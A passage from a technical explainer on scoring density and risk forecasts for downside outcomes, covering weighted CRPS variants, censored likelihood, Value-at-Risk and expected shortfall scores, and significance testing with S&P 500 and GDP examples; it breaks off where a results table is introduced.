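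Once the evaluator has fixed the main threshold, it is also useful to plot the average twCRPS against t. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, recommends this plot because it shows both tail and overall performance. As t rises, the score approaches the ordinary CRPS. The slope of the curve at any t is the average Brier score for that threshold, so two forecasters' curves move apart where one better predicts whether the outcome will fall below t. If the forecasters' ranking holds over a wide range around the chosen threshold, the exact choice matters little.

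### Thresholds taken from the forecast itself

The score is no longer proper if the lower tail is defined as everything below the forecast's own 5 per cent quantile, because the forecaster then controls which region counts. This definition may seem natural because the threshold moves with conditions and nobody has to choose it.

Suppose the threshold is the forecast's own 5 per cent quantile, and growth really has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Reporting the true distribution gives an expected score of 0.041. A forecaster who instead reports a normal distribution with mean −50 and standard deviation 0.01 scores less than 0.00001 every year. The score then covers only values up to just below −50. Growth is always higher than that, so the only penalty is for false alarms, and it applies only over the tiny range where F rises from 0 to 0.05. With a fixed threshold of zero, the same report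 would score about 50 in every year without a recession.

The qwCRPS would heavily penalise the forecast at −50, so it doesn't have this weakness. The weakness comes from combining the threshold form of the score with a region the forecaster can move.

The Tail-CRPS in *DeepLévy* also takes its regions from the forecast's own quantiles. Because it covers both tails, a narrow forecast placed far too low would receive a large penalty in the upper region. A forecaster can instead improve the score by making the forecast too wide. If the outcome is standard normal, the correct forecast has an expected Tail-CRPS of 0.090. Doubling the standard deviation cuts this to 0.013, even though it raises the expected ordinary CRPS from 0.56 to 0.66.

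*DeepLévy* acknowledges that a wider forecast can reduce the penalty, and mentions fixed external thresholds as a stricter alternative. Its method, which produces very heavy-tailed forecasts, scored better than the closest rival, a mixture of Student's t distributions, on the Tail-CRPS (0.461 against 0.479) but worse on the ordinary CRPS (0.293 against 0.266). The better Tail-CRPS is therefore weak evidence of better tails, especially as the paper tested only on heavy-tailed stretches of its two real data sets, which again selects by outcome. Its coverage figures are more convincing. About 97.6 per cent of outcomes fell below the method's 99.5 per cent quantile, against 96.5 per cent for the rival, so both underestimated the upper extremes, but *DeepLévy* did so by less.

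Forecast-dependent regions have uses other than comparing forecasts. De Punder and colleagues mention work by Mitchell and Weale, who base statistical inference on the central region of a forecast distribution. An evaluator who wants to compare forecasts using a threshold that adapts to conditions can take the threshold from a simple reference model that isn't being compared, and apply it to every forecast.

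### Names and software

The names of these scores can be misleading. Taillardat and colleagues use "weighted quantile CRPS" for a score that counts outcomes above a fixed value q, which is a threshold-weighted CRPS. Biegert and colleagues plot their twCRPS against quantile levels, but these are levels of the historical data used to set the threshold, not of the forecast. The formula shows which type a score is, because a threshold-weighted score integrates over outcomes and a quantile-weighted score integrates over levels between 0 and 1.

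The function `twcrps_sample` in the R package scoringRules computes the twCRPS for forecasts given as simulated draws. Setting `a = -Inf` and `b = t` selects the region below t. For other weights, the user supplies the transformation v, not the weight u, through the argument `chain_func`. Allen notes that the package's weighted scores work only on samples, so a user with a normal or other standard distribution must first draw from it. In an example on rainfall, Allen uses 1,000 draws per forecast. The documentation for another package, scoringrules (all lowercase), covers the same family of scores.

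The sharp lower-tail weight requires no special software. In R, `crps_sample(pmin(y, t), pmin(dat, t))` caps the outcomes and draws at `t` and passes them to the ordinary CRPS function. Allen's extension covers threshold-weighted and outcome-weighted scores but not the qwCRPS, which can be computed as a sum over sorted draws in a few lines of code.

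## Other proper scores for downside risk

The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up Brier scores, so it penalises a forecaster only lightly for calling a rare disaster nearly impossible. The log score penalises that mistake heavily, but it covers the whole distribution, so good forecasting elsewhere can hide a bad lower tail. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Focusing on regions of interest in forecast evaluation*, give an example with a standard normal outcome. One forecast is correct above zero but has too heavy a lower tail, and the other is its mirror image. The two have the same expected log score, although a risk manager should prefer the second, whose lower tail is correct.

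### The conditional and censored likelihood scores

In *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* (2008; journal version 2011), Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk found two ways to restrict the log score to a region while keeping it proper. They imagine that the evaluator first learns whether the outcome is at or below the threshold t, and then learns its exact value. The forecast probability that the outcome is at or below t is F(t). Given that it is, the forecast density at the value y is f(y)/F(t).

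The conditional likelihood score grades only the second step, and only for bad outcomes:

CL = −log(f(y)/F(t)) if y ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The censored likelihood score grades the first step as well:

CSL = −log f(y) if y ≤ t, and −log(1 − F(t)) otherwise

Both scores are proper, but the conditional score does not depend on how likely the forecaster thought a bad outcome was. Suppose growth has mean 2, standard deviation 2 and a 5 per cent probability of falling below −1.29. A forecaster gets the shape of the density right below −1.29 but gives that region a probability of only 1 per cent, so the forecast density there is a fifth of the true one. The conditional score divides this density by F(t), which is also a fifth of its true value, so the error cancels.

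| Score with t = −1.29 | Forecaster | Growth above −1.29 | Growth of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Correct, 5% | 0 | 1.74 |
| Conditional | Understated, 1% | 0 | 1.74 |
| Censored | Correct, 5% | 0.051 | 4.74 |
| Censored | Understated, 1% | 0.010 | 6.35 |

The two forecasters always tie under the conditional score. Under the censored score, the second gains 0.041 relative to the first in each good year and loses log 5, or 1.61, in each bad one. The first forecaster, who is correct, therefore has the better average if more than 2.5 per cent of years are bad.

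The censored score is the sum of the conditional score and the log score for the event that the outcome is at or below t. The two parts are worth reporting separately because they show whether a forecaster misjudged how often such outcomes occur or how severe they are. On its own, the conditional score suits only someone who cares solely about severity, such as the designer of a stress test that assumes a crash.

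Diks and colleagues also allow a smooth weight w(y) that falls gradually from 1 for very bad outcomes to 0 for good ones. The censored score becomes

−w(y) log f(y) − (1 − w(y)) log(1 − ∫ w(z)f(z) dz)

The first term alone, which is the score behind the weighted likelihood ratio test, rewards forecasters for exaggerating the tail. The second term removes that reward by penalising the probability that the forecast puts on bad outcomes. The sum is proper because it can be derived from an experiment in which the evaluator tosses a biased coin after each outcome y. With probability w(y) the evaluator learns the exact value, and otherwise learns only that the coin came up the other way. An honest forecast has the best expected log score in this experiment, and averaging that log score over the coin toss gives the sum.

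Berkowitz's censored normal likelihood, an older score with a similar name, is unsafe for comparing forecasts. It first converts the outcome to Φ⁻¹(F(y)), which has a standard normal distribution if the forecast is correct. It then applies the normal log score if F(y) is below a level such as 0.05, and a fixed penalty of −log 0.95 otherwise. Diks and colleagues accept it as a check on a single forecast but warn against using it to rank several. At the 5 per cent level, a correct forecaster has an average penalty of 0.20, but a forecaster who puts the 5 per cent quantile below any plausible outcome receives only the fixed penalty of 0.05 every time.

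### Strict local propriety and how to restore it

In Holzmann and Klar's theory, the censored likelihood is strictly locally proper, like the twCRPS with a sharp lower-tail weight. This means that a forecast gets the best expected score only if it matches the true distribution throughout the region, and its shape elsewhere doesn't matter. The conditional score is only "proportionally locally proper", because a forecast also gets the best expected score if its density in the region is a constant multiple of the true one.

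They fix this by adding a strictly proper score for whether the outcome falls in the region. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) lists the log score and the Brier score as options. Adding the log score to the conditional likelihood gives the censored likelihood. Adding the Brier score to the truncated CRPS, which evaluates only severity, makes that score strictly locally proper too.

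A practical flaw of the second combination is that its ranking of forecasters can depend on the unit of the outcome. It adds the truncated CRPS, which is in that unit, to the Brier score, which has no unit. Suppose one forecaster's errors in the probability of a recession add 0.02 to the average Brier score, and another's errors in its severity add 0.01 percentage points to the average truncated CRPS. The second forecaster is ahead by 0.01. If the evaluator measures growth in hundredths of a percentage point instead, the severity errors add 1, and the first forecaster is ahead by 0.98. The censored likelihood doesn't have this problem, since a change of unit adds the same constant to every forecaster's score in a bad year.

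Holzmann and Klar discuss a third version of the log score, the penalised weighted likelihood of Pelenis. For the lower tail, it is −log f(y) − 1 + F(t) if y ≤ t, and F(t) otherwise. When the tail probability is small, F(t) is close to the censored score's −log(1 − F(t)), so the two scores usually behave alike. Unlike the censored score, Pelenis's version guarantees that a forecaster who scores better on growth below −2 and on growth between −2 and 0 also scores better on growth below 0.

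De Punder and colleagues restore strict local propriety without adding a second score. They replace every outcome outside the region with a single label, such as "not in the tail", and assign that label all the probability that the forecast puts outside the region. The evaluator then applies a strictly proper score to the simplified distribution and outcome. This leaves the forecast inside the region unchanged and preserves the total probability of the tail, which the conditional score discards.

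With the log score, this method gives the censored likelihood. The CRPS depends on distances between outcomes, so the label must have a value on the outcome scale. If that value is t, the simplified forecast is the capped forecast, and the score is the twCRPS. The censored likelihood and the twCRPS therefore apply different scores to the same censored distribution, and choosing between them is much like choosing between the log score and the CRPS.

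The method also works with scores such as the quadratic score, which for a density is ∫ f(z)² dz − 2f(y) and stays finite when an outcome has zero density. But after censoring, this score combines densities, which are measured per percentage point, with the label's probability, which has no unit. The ranking of forecasts can therefore again depend on the unit of measurement. For a lower tail, the log score and the CRPS are the safer choices.

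### When to use the censored likelihood

The censored likelihood suits an evaluator who has full densities from every forecaster and wants to penalize those who assign too little probability to large losses. De Punder and colleagues find that tests based on censored scores usually distinguish between forecasts at least as well as tests based on conditional scores.

Another advantage of the censored likelihood is that it penalizes proportional errors equally at every scale. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) studies this property. If losses beyond the threshold follow an exponential distribution and a forecaster states half their true average size, the mistake adds 0.31 to the score on average for each bad outcome, whether the true average is 1 point or 10. Under the twCRPS, the penalty would be ten times as large when the true average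 is 10. A bank that pools scores from many portfolios, each with its own threshold, may therefore prefer the censored likelihood, because the most volatile portfolios don't dominate the average.

However, the score needs a density below t, so a forecaster who supplies only a few quantiles can't be scored unless someone fits a distribution to them. If the forecast is a set of simulated draws, the evaluator has to smooth them first, and smoothing is least reliable in the tail. If a Bayesian model produces draws of its parameters, the evaluator can avoid smoothing by computing the forecast density at the outcome for each parameter draw and averaging the results.

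As with the ordinary log score, the penalty can be infinite. The evaluator should decide how to treat such cases before the comparison. Dropping the observation without saying so would hide the error that the score is meant to detect.

The score is also sensitive to data revisions because it jumps at the threshold. With t = 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for both forecasts, a forecast with mean 2 scores 0.20 better than one with mean 1 if growth is just above zero, but 0.38 worse if growth is just below zero. Revising GDP growth from 0.1 to −0.1 per cent would therefore reverse the result for that year, while the twCRPS would hardly change. A smooth weight reduces the problem.

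### The asymmetric score

Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2022), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts with Asymmetric Loss Functions*, focus on the direction of the error instead of a region of outcomes. A policymaker who fears a fall in employment may mind a forecast that is too optimistic more than one that is too pessimistic by the same amount. The CRPS penalises both equally if the forecast has the right shape and is only shifted up or down.

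Their asymmetric continuous probability score has a parameter c between 0 and 1. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, it is

∫ (F(z)² − c²)/T(z) dz to the left of y + ∫ ((1 − F(z))² − (1 − c)²)/T(z) dz to the right of y

where T(z) is c² if F(z) ≤ c and (1 − c)² if F(z) > c. Values of c near 0 penalise excessive optimism, and values near 1 penalise excessive pessimism. The integrals are infinite over the whole line, so the evaluator has to restrict them to a fixed range that covers every forecast and outcome.

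Suppose again that growth has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. With c = 0.05, a forecast that is one point too high throughout adds 0.93 to the expected score, and one that is a point too low adds 0.57. With c = 0.5 the two penalties are equal.

This score is equivalent to a quantile-weighted CRPS with weight v(α) equal to 1/c² for levels below c and 1/(1 − c)² for levels above it. Adding up the vertical strips between the forecast and the outcome, as before, gives a result that exceeds the integrand above by exactly 1 at every z. The two scores therefore differ only by the length of the range, which is the same for every forecaster, so they always give the same ranking. At c = 0.05, each level below 0.05 gets 361 times the weight of each level above it. For a correct normal forecast, the levels below 0.05 contribute 78 per cent of the expected quantile-weighted score, compared with 1 per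 cent under the ordinary CRPS.

The equivalence explains a result from a simulation in which Iacopini and colleagues compared four wrong forecasts of an outcome with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The forecast with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 had the best CRPS. With c = 0.05, the forecast with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 had the best asymmetric score, although its mean is further from the true mean. Its 5 per cent quantile is −1.64, much closer to the true value of −1.29 than the other forecast's 1.36. The simulation used only one sample of 100 outcomes, but the quantiles explain why the ranking changed.

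It also gives a simple way to choose c. The best single-number forecast under the asymmetric score is the quantile at level c, so a user who acts on the 5 per cent quantile should set c to 0.05. Unlike a sharp cut-off at τ, the score gives some weight to every level and remains strictly proper for the whole distribution.

Iacopini and colleagues add two weighted versions. The one with a fixed weight on the outcome scale is proper. The quantile-weighted version is not, although they state that it is strictly proper, because its weight at each point z depends on the forecast probability F(z). Suppose c = 0.5, the weight is the standard lower-tail (1 − α)², and growth falls below z with probability 5 per cent. On their scale, where higher is better, the expected score at z is 0.73 for a forecaster who states 5 per cent and 0.79 for one who states 1 per cent, so the forecaster gains by understating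 the risk. An evaluator who wants both asymmetry and a quantile weight should multiply the two weights and use the ordinary qwCRPS.

### Scoring a Value-at-Risk forecast

Many banks and economists issue a single risk figure instead of a distribution. For such forecasts, the counterpart of a strictly proper score is a strictly consistent score, whose expected value is best only when the forecaster reports the figure's true value.

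For Value-at-Risk, the usual choice is the quantile score at one level. It isn't the only one. As Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, explain, any score of the form

(1{y ≤ v} − α)(G(v) − G(y))

is strictly consistent for the α-quantile v, as long as G is strictly increasing. The quantile score takes G(x) = 2x, which penalises each unit of distance equally.

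Risk managers often just count how many returns fall below the Value-at-Risk figure, but this count can't show which of two forecasters knows more. Fissler and colleagues describe a setting in which each day's return has variance 1 around a mean that varies from day to day, also with variance 1. An informed forecaster knows the day's mean. An uninformed one always issues the long-run distribution, which has variance 2. Returns fall below each forecaster's 5 per cent quantile on 5 per cent of days. But the expected quantile score is 0.21 for the informed forecaster and 0.29 for the uninformed one, which is 41 per cent higher.

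The quantile score at one level does not evaluate how well a forecast describes losses beyond that quantile. Partly for this reason, the Basel III banking rules put new emphasis on expected shortfall.

### Why expected shortfall needs a partner

Weber and Gneiting showed in separate papers that no strictly consistent score exists for expected shortfall alone. A small example illustrates why. In one state, the return is certain to be −4, so the expected shortfall at the 5 per cent level is −4. In another, the return is −8 with probability 2.5 per cent and 0 otherwise. The worst 5 per cent of cases are then half −8 and half 0, so the expected shortfall is again −4.

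If a strictly consistent score existed, −4 would be the best report in each state. It would also be the best report for someone who thinks the two states equally likely, because that person's expected score is the average of the expected scores in the two states. But the expected shortfall of the combined distribution is −5, because the worst 5 per cent of cases now consist of 1.25 percentage points of probability at −8 and 3.75 at −4. The score would therefore favour −4 over the correct value, which a strictly consistent score cannot do.

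The variance has the same problem, which is solved by asking for the mean as well. In *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved that expected shortfall can be scored together with Value-at-Risk at the same level, and described the family of scores that do this. The result disproved a conjecture that such a pairing was generally impossible.

Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017), in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*, recommend one member of this family. For a stated Value-at-Risk v and expected shortfall e, both negative and with e no higher than v, it is

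L = −1{y ≤ v}(v − y)/(αe) + v/e + log(−e) − 1

Let A = v − 1{y ≤ v}(v − y)/α, so that the score is L = A/e + log(−e) − 1. The expected value of A is largest when v is the true Value-at-Risk, and it then equals the true expected shortfall, ES. Because e is negative, the largest expected A gives the smallest expected L, so the forecaster does best by reporting the true Value-at-Risk. The expected score is then ES/e + log(−e) − 1, and its slope in e is (e − ES)/e². The slope is zero only at e = ES, which is therefore the best report.

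Suppose daily returns in per cent have a standard normal distribution. The true 5 per cent Value-at-Risk is −1.64 and the true expected shortfall is −2.06. Three forecasters state the correct Value-at-Risk but different expected shortfalls.

| Stated shortfall | Score if the return is above −1.64 | Score if the return is −3 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.70 | 0.50 | 16.44 | 0.744 |
| −2.06 (correct) | 0.52 | 13.66 | 0.724 |
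| −3.00 | 0.65 | 9.68 | 0.786 |

Stating a larger shortfall raises the penalty slightly on every ordinary day and reduces it on very bad ones. The correct figure gives the best average score. The quantile score, by contrast, would be the same for all three forecasters every day.

Patton and colleagues chose this member because the score difference between two forecasters doesn't change if all returns and forecasts double. The logarithm requires a negative shortfall forecast, so the score works for daily returns but not for GDP growth in a calm year if even the worst 5 per cent of cases average above zero. Fissler and colleagues mention another member of the family, which uses the exponential function and accepts forecasts of either sign. But it depends on the unit. The factor exp(e) is 0.13 for a shortfall of −2.06 per cent and 0.98 if the same shortfall is written as −0.0206.

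Different consistent scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, so *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) develops a way to compare forecasts under a whole class of them. If one forecaster does best under every score in the class, the choice of score doesn't matter. Otherwise, a regulator has to fix the score in advance, or each bank could pick the one that suits it. *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016) sets out the families of consistent scores available for banking regulation, including those for expectiles, a less common risk measure.

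### One number or the whole tail

The joint score and the quantile-weighted CRPS (qwCRPS) both use quantile scores. In the joint score, A equals y − QS/(2α), where QS is the quantile score at level α, so the Value-at-Risk forecast affects the joint score only through that quantile score. A qwCRPS restricted to levels below τ adds up the quantile scores at all those levels. Expected shortfall at level τ is the average of the quantiles below τ, so a forecast with the best expected qwCRPS also has the correct expected shortfall.

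Forecasts with different tails can receive the same joint score for Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall. For example, one forecast of daily returns, in per cent, is standard normal. A second is identical above −1.64 but puts 4.5 per cent of the probability at −1.64 and 0.5 per cent at −5.82. Both have a Value-at-Risk of −1.64 and an expected shortfall of −2.06, so they receive the same joint score every day. But the probability of a loss of more than 5 per cent is about one in 3.5 million under the first forecast and one in 200 under the second. A bank whose capital would run out at a loss of 5 per cent needs to know which is right, and the qwCRPS can distinguish them.

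An evaluator can narrow this gap by asking the forecaster for more figures. Fissler and Ziegel show that a weighted average of expected shortfalls at several levels also has a consistent score if the forecaster supplies the quantile at each of those levels. With enough levels, though, the forecaster describes most of the tail, and the qwCRPS is simpler.

Scores for one or two figures make sense when a decision depends on those figures, as when a rule ties a bank's capital to its expected shortfall. They are also fairer to forecasters who claim to predict only those figures. When the decision depends on expected shortfall, the qwCRPS shouldn't replace the joint score just because it covers more of the tail. If no forecast is perfect, the forecast that best describes the whole tail may not give the best expected shortfall figure.

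| Score | What the forecaster supplies | What it examines | Penalty for a very bad outcome | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| twCRPS below t | Distribution or draws | Outcomes below t | Rises in proportion to the distance | Warning of recessions or other fixed disasters |
| qwCRPS below τ | Low quantiles or draws | The forecast's lowest quantiles | Rises in proportion to the distance | Capital or reserves set in every period |
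| Conditional likelihood | Density below t | Severity only, not the tail's total probability | Depends on the density, can be infinite | Stress tests that take a crash as given |
| Censored likelihood | Density below t | Severity and total probability | Depends on the density, can be infinite | Strict comparison of full density models |
| Asymmetric score, small c | Distribution or draws | All levels, mainly those below c | Rises steeply in proportion to the distance | Users who fear optimistic forecasts |
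| Quantile score | One quantile | One level | Rises in proportion to the distance | Value-at-Risk, growth-at-risk |
| Joint score | Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall | The quantile and the average beyond it | Rises in proportion to the distance, more slowly if the stated shortfall was large | Bank capital based on expected shortfall |

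## Testing whether a difference in tail scores is real

A better average tail score may be due to luck, because a few bad outcomes often decide the comparison. In the earlier examples, forecaster B does better in crashes and forecaster A does better in ordinary years, so adding or removing one crash from the sample can change which forecaster scores better. A significance test compares the difference between the two averages with the differences that chance alone would produce.

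### The Diebold–Mariano test

Economists usually rely on a test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. They designed it for single-number forecasts, but it works with any proper score S. To compare forecasters F and G over n periods, the evaluator takes four steps:

1. Compute the score difference in each period, d = S(F, y) − S(G, y).
2. Average the differences to get d̄.
3. Estimate their variance σ̂², allowing for any dependence between neighbouring periods.
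4. Compute DM = √n d̄/σ̂.

If the two forecasters have the same expected score, DM has roughly a standard normal distribution in a long sample. A negative value favours F. In a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the difference is significant if DM is below −1.96 or above 1.96.

For forecasts one period ahead, σ̂² can be the ordinary variance of the differences. Longer horizons need more care because the outcomes overlap. If a forecaster predicts growth over the next four quarters and does so every quarter, two consecutive outcomes have three quarters in common, and the score differences will be similar too. For forecasts k periods ahead, Lerch and colleagues follow Gneiting and Ranjan in using

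σ̂² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γ_{k−1})

where γ₀ is the ordinary variance and γ_j is the covariance between differences j periods apart. The sum stops at k − 1 because the errors of an ideal forecaster are unrelated once they are k periods apart.

Take A and B under the threshold-weighted CRPS with a threshold of zero. A's score minus B's is −0.12 in an ordinary year and 0.68 in a crash. Suppose the sample has 40 separate years, four of them crashes. Then

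d̄ = (36 × (−0.12) + 4 × 0.68)/40 = −0.04

σ̂² = 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.80² = 0.0576, so σ̂ = 0.24

DM = √40 × (−0.04)/0.24 = −1.05

A has the better average score, but two equally good forecasters would show a gap at least this large about 29 per cent of the time. If crashes kept occurring in one year out of ten, DM would take about 140 years to reach −1.96.

Now suppose the evaluator has 160 quarterly forecasts of four-quarter growth from the same 40 years. The differences have the same mean and ordinary variance as before, and their correlations at lags of one, two and three quarters are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The formula makes σ̂² four times as large, and DM is again −1.05. An evaluator who ignored the overlap would get −2.11 and conclude that A is significantly better, although the extra forecasts contain almost no new information.

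The formula can produce a negative variance. Diks and colleagues avoid this by multiplying each γ_j by 1 − j/J, where J is the fourth root of n, rounded down. With 160 forecasts, J is only 3, which gives the third covariance no weight and shrinks the other two. DM would then be −1.38, so J should be well above the forecast horizon. Dependence between score differences can also last longer than the overlap. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020) cites McCracken's finding that slowly fading dependence is the most frequent problem with the test in economic data.

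The normal distribution is only a large-sample approximation, so *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) advises making the evaluation period as long as possible. For a tail score, the number of bad outcomes matters more than the number of periods. Suppose F beats G by the same large amount in m separate crises, and the other differences are negligible. The size of DM is then

√(m/(1 − m/n))

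which is close to √m in a long sample. With one crisis DM is about 1, however much better F did in it. It takes about four crises, all pointing the same way, to reach 1.96.

### Model confidence sets

Comparing many models two at a time produces false positives. Six models make 15 pairs, and 15 independent tests at the 5 per cent level would give at least one false positive 54 per cent of the time. Hansen, Lunde and Nason's model confidence set, introduced in 2011, tests all the models together.

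The evaluator starts with every model, computes DM for each pair and takes the largest absolute value. To see how large this value could be by chance, the evaluator resamples the score differences many times, using blocks of consecutive periods to preserve the dependence between neighbours. If the observed value is too large to attribute to chance, the evaluator drops the worst-performing model and repeats the test on the rest. The procedure stops when the remaining models show no significant difference.

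At a confidence level of 0.90, the final set contains the model with the best expected score in at least about 90 per cent of long samples. That model may still be poor if all the candidates are. A large final set usually means that the evidence is weak, not that the models are equally good.

### How often the tail is empty

If a 5 per cent quantile is correct and outcomes are independent, the chance that n outcomes all stay above it is 0.95ⁿ.

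| Number of forecasts | No outcome below the 5 per cent quantile | No outcome below the 1 per cent quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 45 | 10% | 64% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 250 | less than 0.001% | 8% |

Recessions and market crashes come in clusters, which makes empty samples more common than the table suggests.

An empty tail does not leave the forecasters level. Suppose F has a thinner lower tail than G, so that F(z) is below G(z) at every z up to the threshold t, and F's low quantiles are all higher than G's. In a period when the outcome is above t and above all the quantiles that count, F's score minus G's is

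twCRPS: ∫ (F(z)² − G(z)²) dz, with z running from −∞ to t

qwCRPS: ∫ 2αv(α)(G⁻¹(α) − F⁻¹(α)) dα, with α running from 0 to τ

Both are negative, so F gets the better score whether or not its tail is too thin. The censored likelihood score uses the density below t and only the total probability above it. Its difference is log((1 − G(t))/(1 − F(t))), which is also negative, so F again gets the better score.

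None of these differences depends on the outcome. If the forecasts also stay constant over time, the score difference is the same in every period and its estimated variance is zero. Any nonzero difference, however small, then makes the DM statistic infinite. If no outcomes fall in the tail, the evaluator should therefore report that there were no tail outcomes to test, whatever result the software gives.

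Score comparisons can also mislead when very few outcomes fall in the tail. In the last section's example, one forecaster gave a probability of 1 per cent to a tail whose true probability was 5 per cent. Under the censored score, that forecaster gained 0.041 relative to the correct forecaster in each good year and lost 1.61 in each bad one. Over 45 years, the forecaster who understates the risk has the better total score if there is at most one bad year, which happens 33 per cent of the time.

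### The case for the ordinary log score

Lerch and colleagues doubt that weighting helps a test at all. They first repeated an experiment by Diks and colleagues in which the outcomes are standard normal. One forecast is correct, and the other is a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same variance, which has heavier tails. The weighted scores count only the region below a threshold. The sample size is chosen for each threshold so that five outcomes are expected below it. For example, the sample has 100 outcomes for a threshold of −1.64 and 500 for −2.33.

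The weighted tests seem to get better at finding the correct forecast as the threshold moves farther into the tail, but the sample also grows, which would help any test. Lerch and colleagues ran the unweighted log score on the same samples, and it did about as well in two-sided tests. In one-sided tests with thresholds far out in the tail, it detected the difference much more often than any weighted score did.

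The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 explains why. It concerns the choice between two fully specified distributions with densities f₀ and f₁. Among all tests with a given rate of false alarms, the one most likely to detect that f₁ is true rejects f₀ when

Σ log f₁(y) − Σ log f₀(y) > c

for a suitable constant c. The left side is the difference between the two forecasters' total log scores. If one of the two forecasts is exactly right, no test based on a weighted score can beat this one. The Diebold–Mariano test with the log score comes close, but has to estimate its critical value from the data.

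Testing only the tail can greatly reduce a test's power. Suppose growth has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. One forecaster states both correctly, and a rival states the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.5. By a normal approximation, a two-sided test with the log score needs about 270 years of data for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With the censored score focused on outcomes below the 5 per cent quantile, it needs about 640 years. The rival's forecasts are too wide everywhere, so a test restricted to the tail discards most of the evidence.

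Since the lemma assumes that one forecast is true, Lerch and colleagues also tried cases in which both are wrong. They used samples of 100 and looked at the upper tail, but the results also apply to losses if the signs are reversed. Their setup has three distributions. The first is standard normal. The second is the same above zero, but below zero it has the heavier tail of a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom. The third is an equal mixture of the first two.

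The test compares the mixture with the heavy-tailed distribution in Scenario A, where the outcomes are normal, and with the normal distribution in Scenario B, where the outcomes come from the heavy-tailed distribution. The mixture should win both times because it is partly right, and no proper score can give it a worse expected score than the other forecast.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
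| True distribution | Normal | Heavy lower tail |
| Forecasts compared | Mixture and heavy-tailed | Mixture and normal |
| Correct rejections as the threshold becomes extreme (twCRPS and censored score) | Rise | Fall to zero |
| Wrong rejections as the threshold becomes extreme (twCRPS and censored score) | – | Rise |

The results in Scenario B come from samples with no outcomes in the tail. At a threshold of −4.6, the true distribution puts only 0.5 per cent of outcomes in the tail, so 61 per cent of samples have none there. In those samples, the normal forecast gets the better weighted score because its tail is thinner. In Scenario A the better forecast happens to have the thinner tail, so Lerch and colleagues suspect that the weighted scores' apparent success there has the same cause.

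Their American data show a milder version of the problem. Over all quarters, the model with changing volatility, which predicts growth or inflation from its own past values, beat the fixed-volatility version with p-values between 0.00 and 0.06 in all but one comparison. (A p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the forecasters are equally good.) Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, p-values were generally larger, and only about eleven quarters had outcomes in the region of interest.

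### When only the tail matters

In *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, Holzmann and Klar (2016) replied that these simulations could not have shown the benefit of weighting. In Scenarios A and B, all the forecasts are correct on the side that the weighted score ignores, so there are no errors there for the weighting to exclude. In the Student t experiment, the wrong forecast is equally wrong in both tails. Weighting helps when a forecaster does well in the tail and badly elsewhere, or the reverse.

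Their own simulation uses the two mirror-image forecasts from the last section, each correct in only one tail. The log score can't distinguish them however long the sample, but with 100 outcomes, a test using the censored score could identify the one with the better upper tail.

Holzmann and Klar found a similar pattern in Deutsche Bank's daily share returns from 2009 to 2016. They compared two versions of GARCH, a model in which volatility depends on its own recent level and on recent returns. One version draws the daily shocks from a symmetric Student t distribution, and the other from a skewed one. A positive value of DM means that the skewed version scored better.

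| Score | Region | DM |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | All returns | −0.61 |
| Censored likelihood | Returns below −3 per cent | 1.65 |
| Censored likelihood | Returns below −1 per cent | 2.30 |
| Censored likelihood | Returns below 0 | 1.31 |
| Censored likelihood | Returns above 0 | −2.10 |

The skewed version seems better for losses and worse for gains, and the two differences nearly cancel in the log score. A risk manager who saw only the first row would conclude that the choice doesn't matter. The evidence for losses is modest, though, because only one of the three thresholds gives a significant result.

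De Punder and colleagues proved the argument as a theorem for forecasts that change over time. Under their two competing hypotheses, the true density matches either f₀ or f₁ throughout the tail, and its shape outside the tail is unspecified. The most powerful test compares the two forecasters' total censored likelihood scores, whatever that outside shape is. When the region of interest is the whole outcome scale, the theorem reduces to the original Neyman–Pearson lemma.

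In the proof, the shape of the distribution outside the tail is unspecified, so it could be the same under both hypotheses. The exact value of a good outcome then provides no evidence either way, which leaves only the values of the bad outcomes and the number of good ones. Applying the ordinary lemma to this reduced data gives the censored likelihood.

The conditional likelihood score does not have this property, because it always gives equal scores to forecasts with the same shape in the tail. If two such forecasts give the tail probabilities of 5 and 10 per cent, a conditional test at the 5 per cent level can do no better than reject at random 5 per cent of the time. The censored test amounts to counting outcomes in the tail. With 100 independent outcomes, it detects a true tail probability of 10 per cent about 63 per cent of the time.

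### The S&P 500 study

De Punder and colleagues then compared the scores on 6,777 daily returns of the S&P 500, from January 1996 to December 2022. They used three volatility models: ordinary GARCH, a version in which market falls affect volatility differently from rises, and "realized GARCH", which adds a separate measure of each day's volatility. They combined each with either normal or Student t shocks, making six models. They estimated every model on the latest 1,000 days and set the threshold at a low quantile of the same 1,000 returns. The test therefore compares whole forecasting methods, including their estimation errors.

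One study computed model confidence sets at the 0.90 level for four types of score and six thresholds, from the 1 per cent to the 25 per cent quantile. For forecasts one day ahead, the censored scores gave a smaller set than the conditional scores in 75 per cent of these 24 comparisons and a larger one in only 4 per cent. On average, the conditional sets had more than twice as many models. When a separate score for the tail probability was added to the conditional scores, the censored set was smaller in only 38 per cent of comparisons and larger in 29 per cent. Most of the censored scores' advantage therefore comes from keeping the tail probability.

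The detailed results also show how much the choice between the log score and the CRPS matters. The table gives the number of models left in the set, again for one-day-ahead forecasts.

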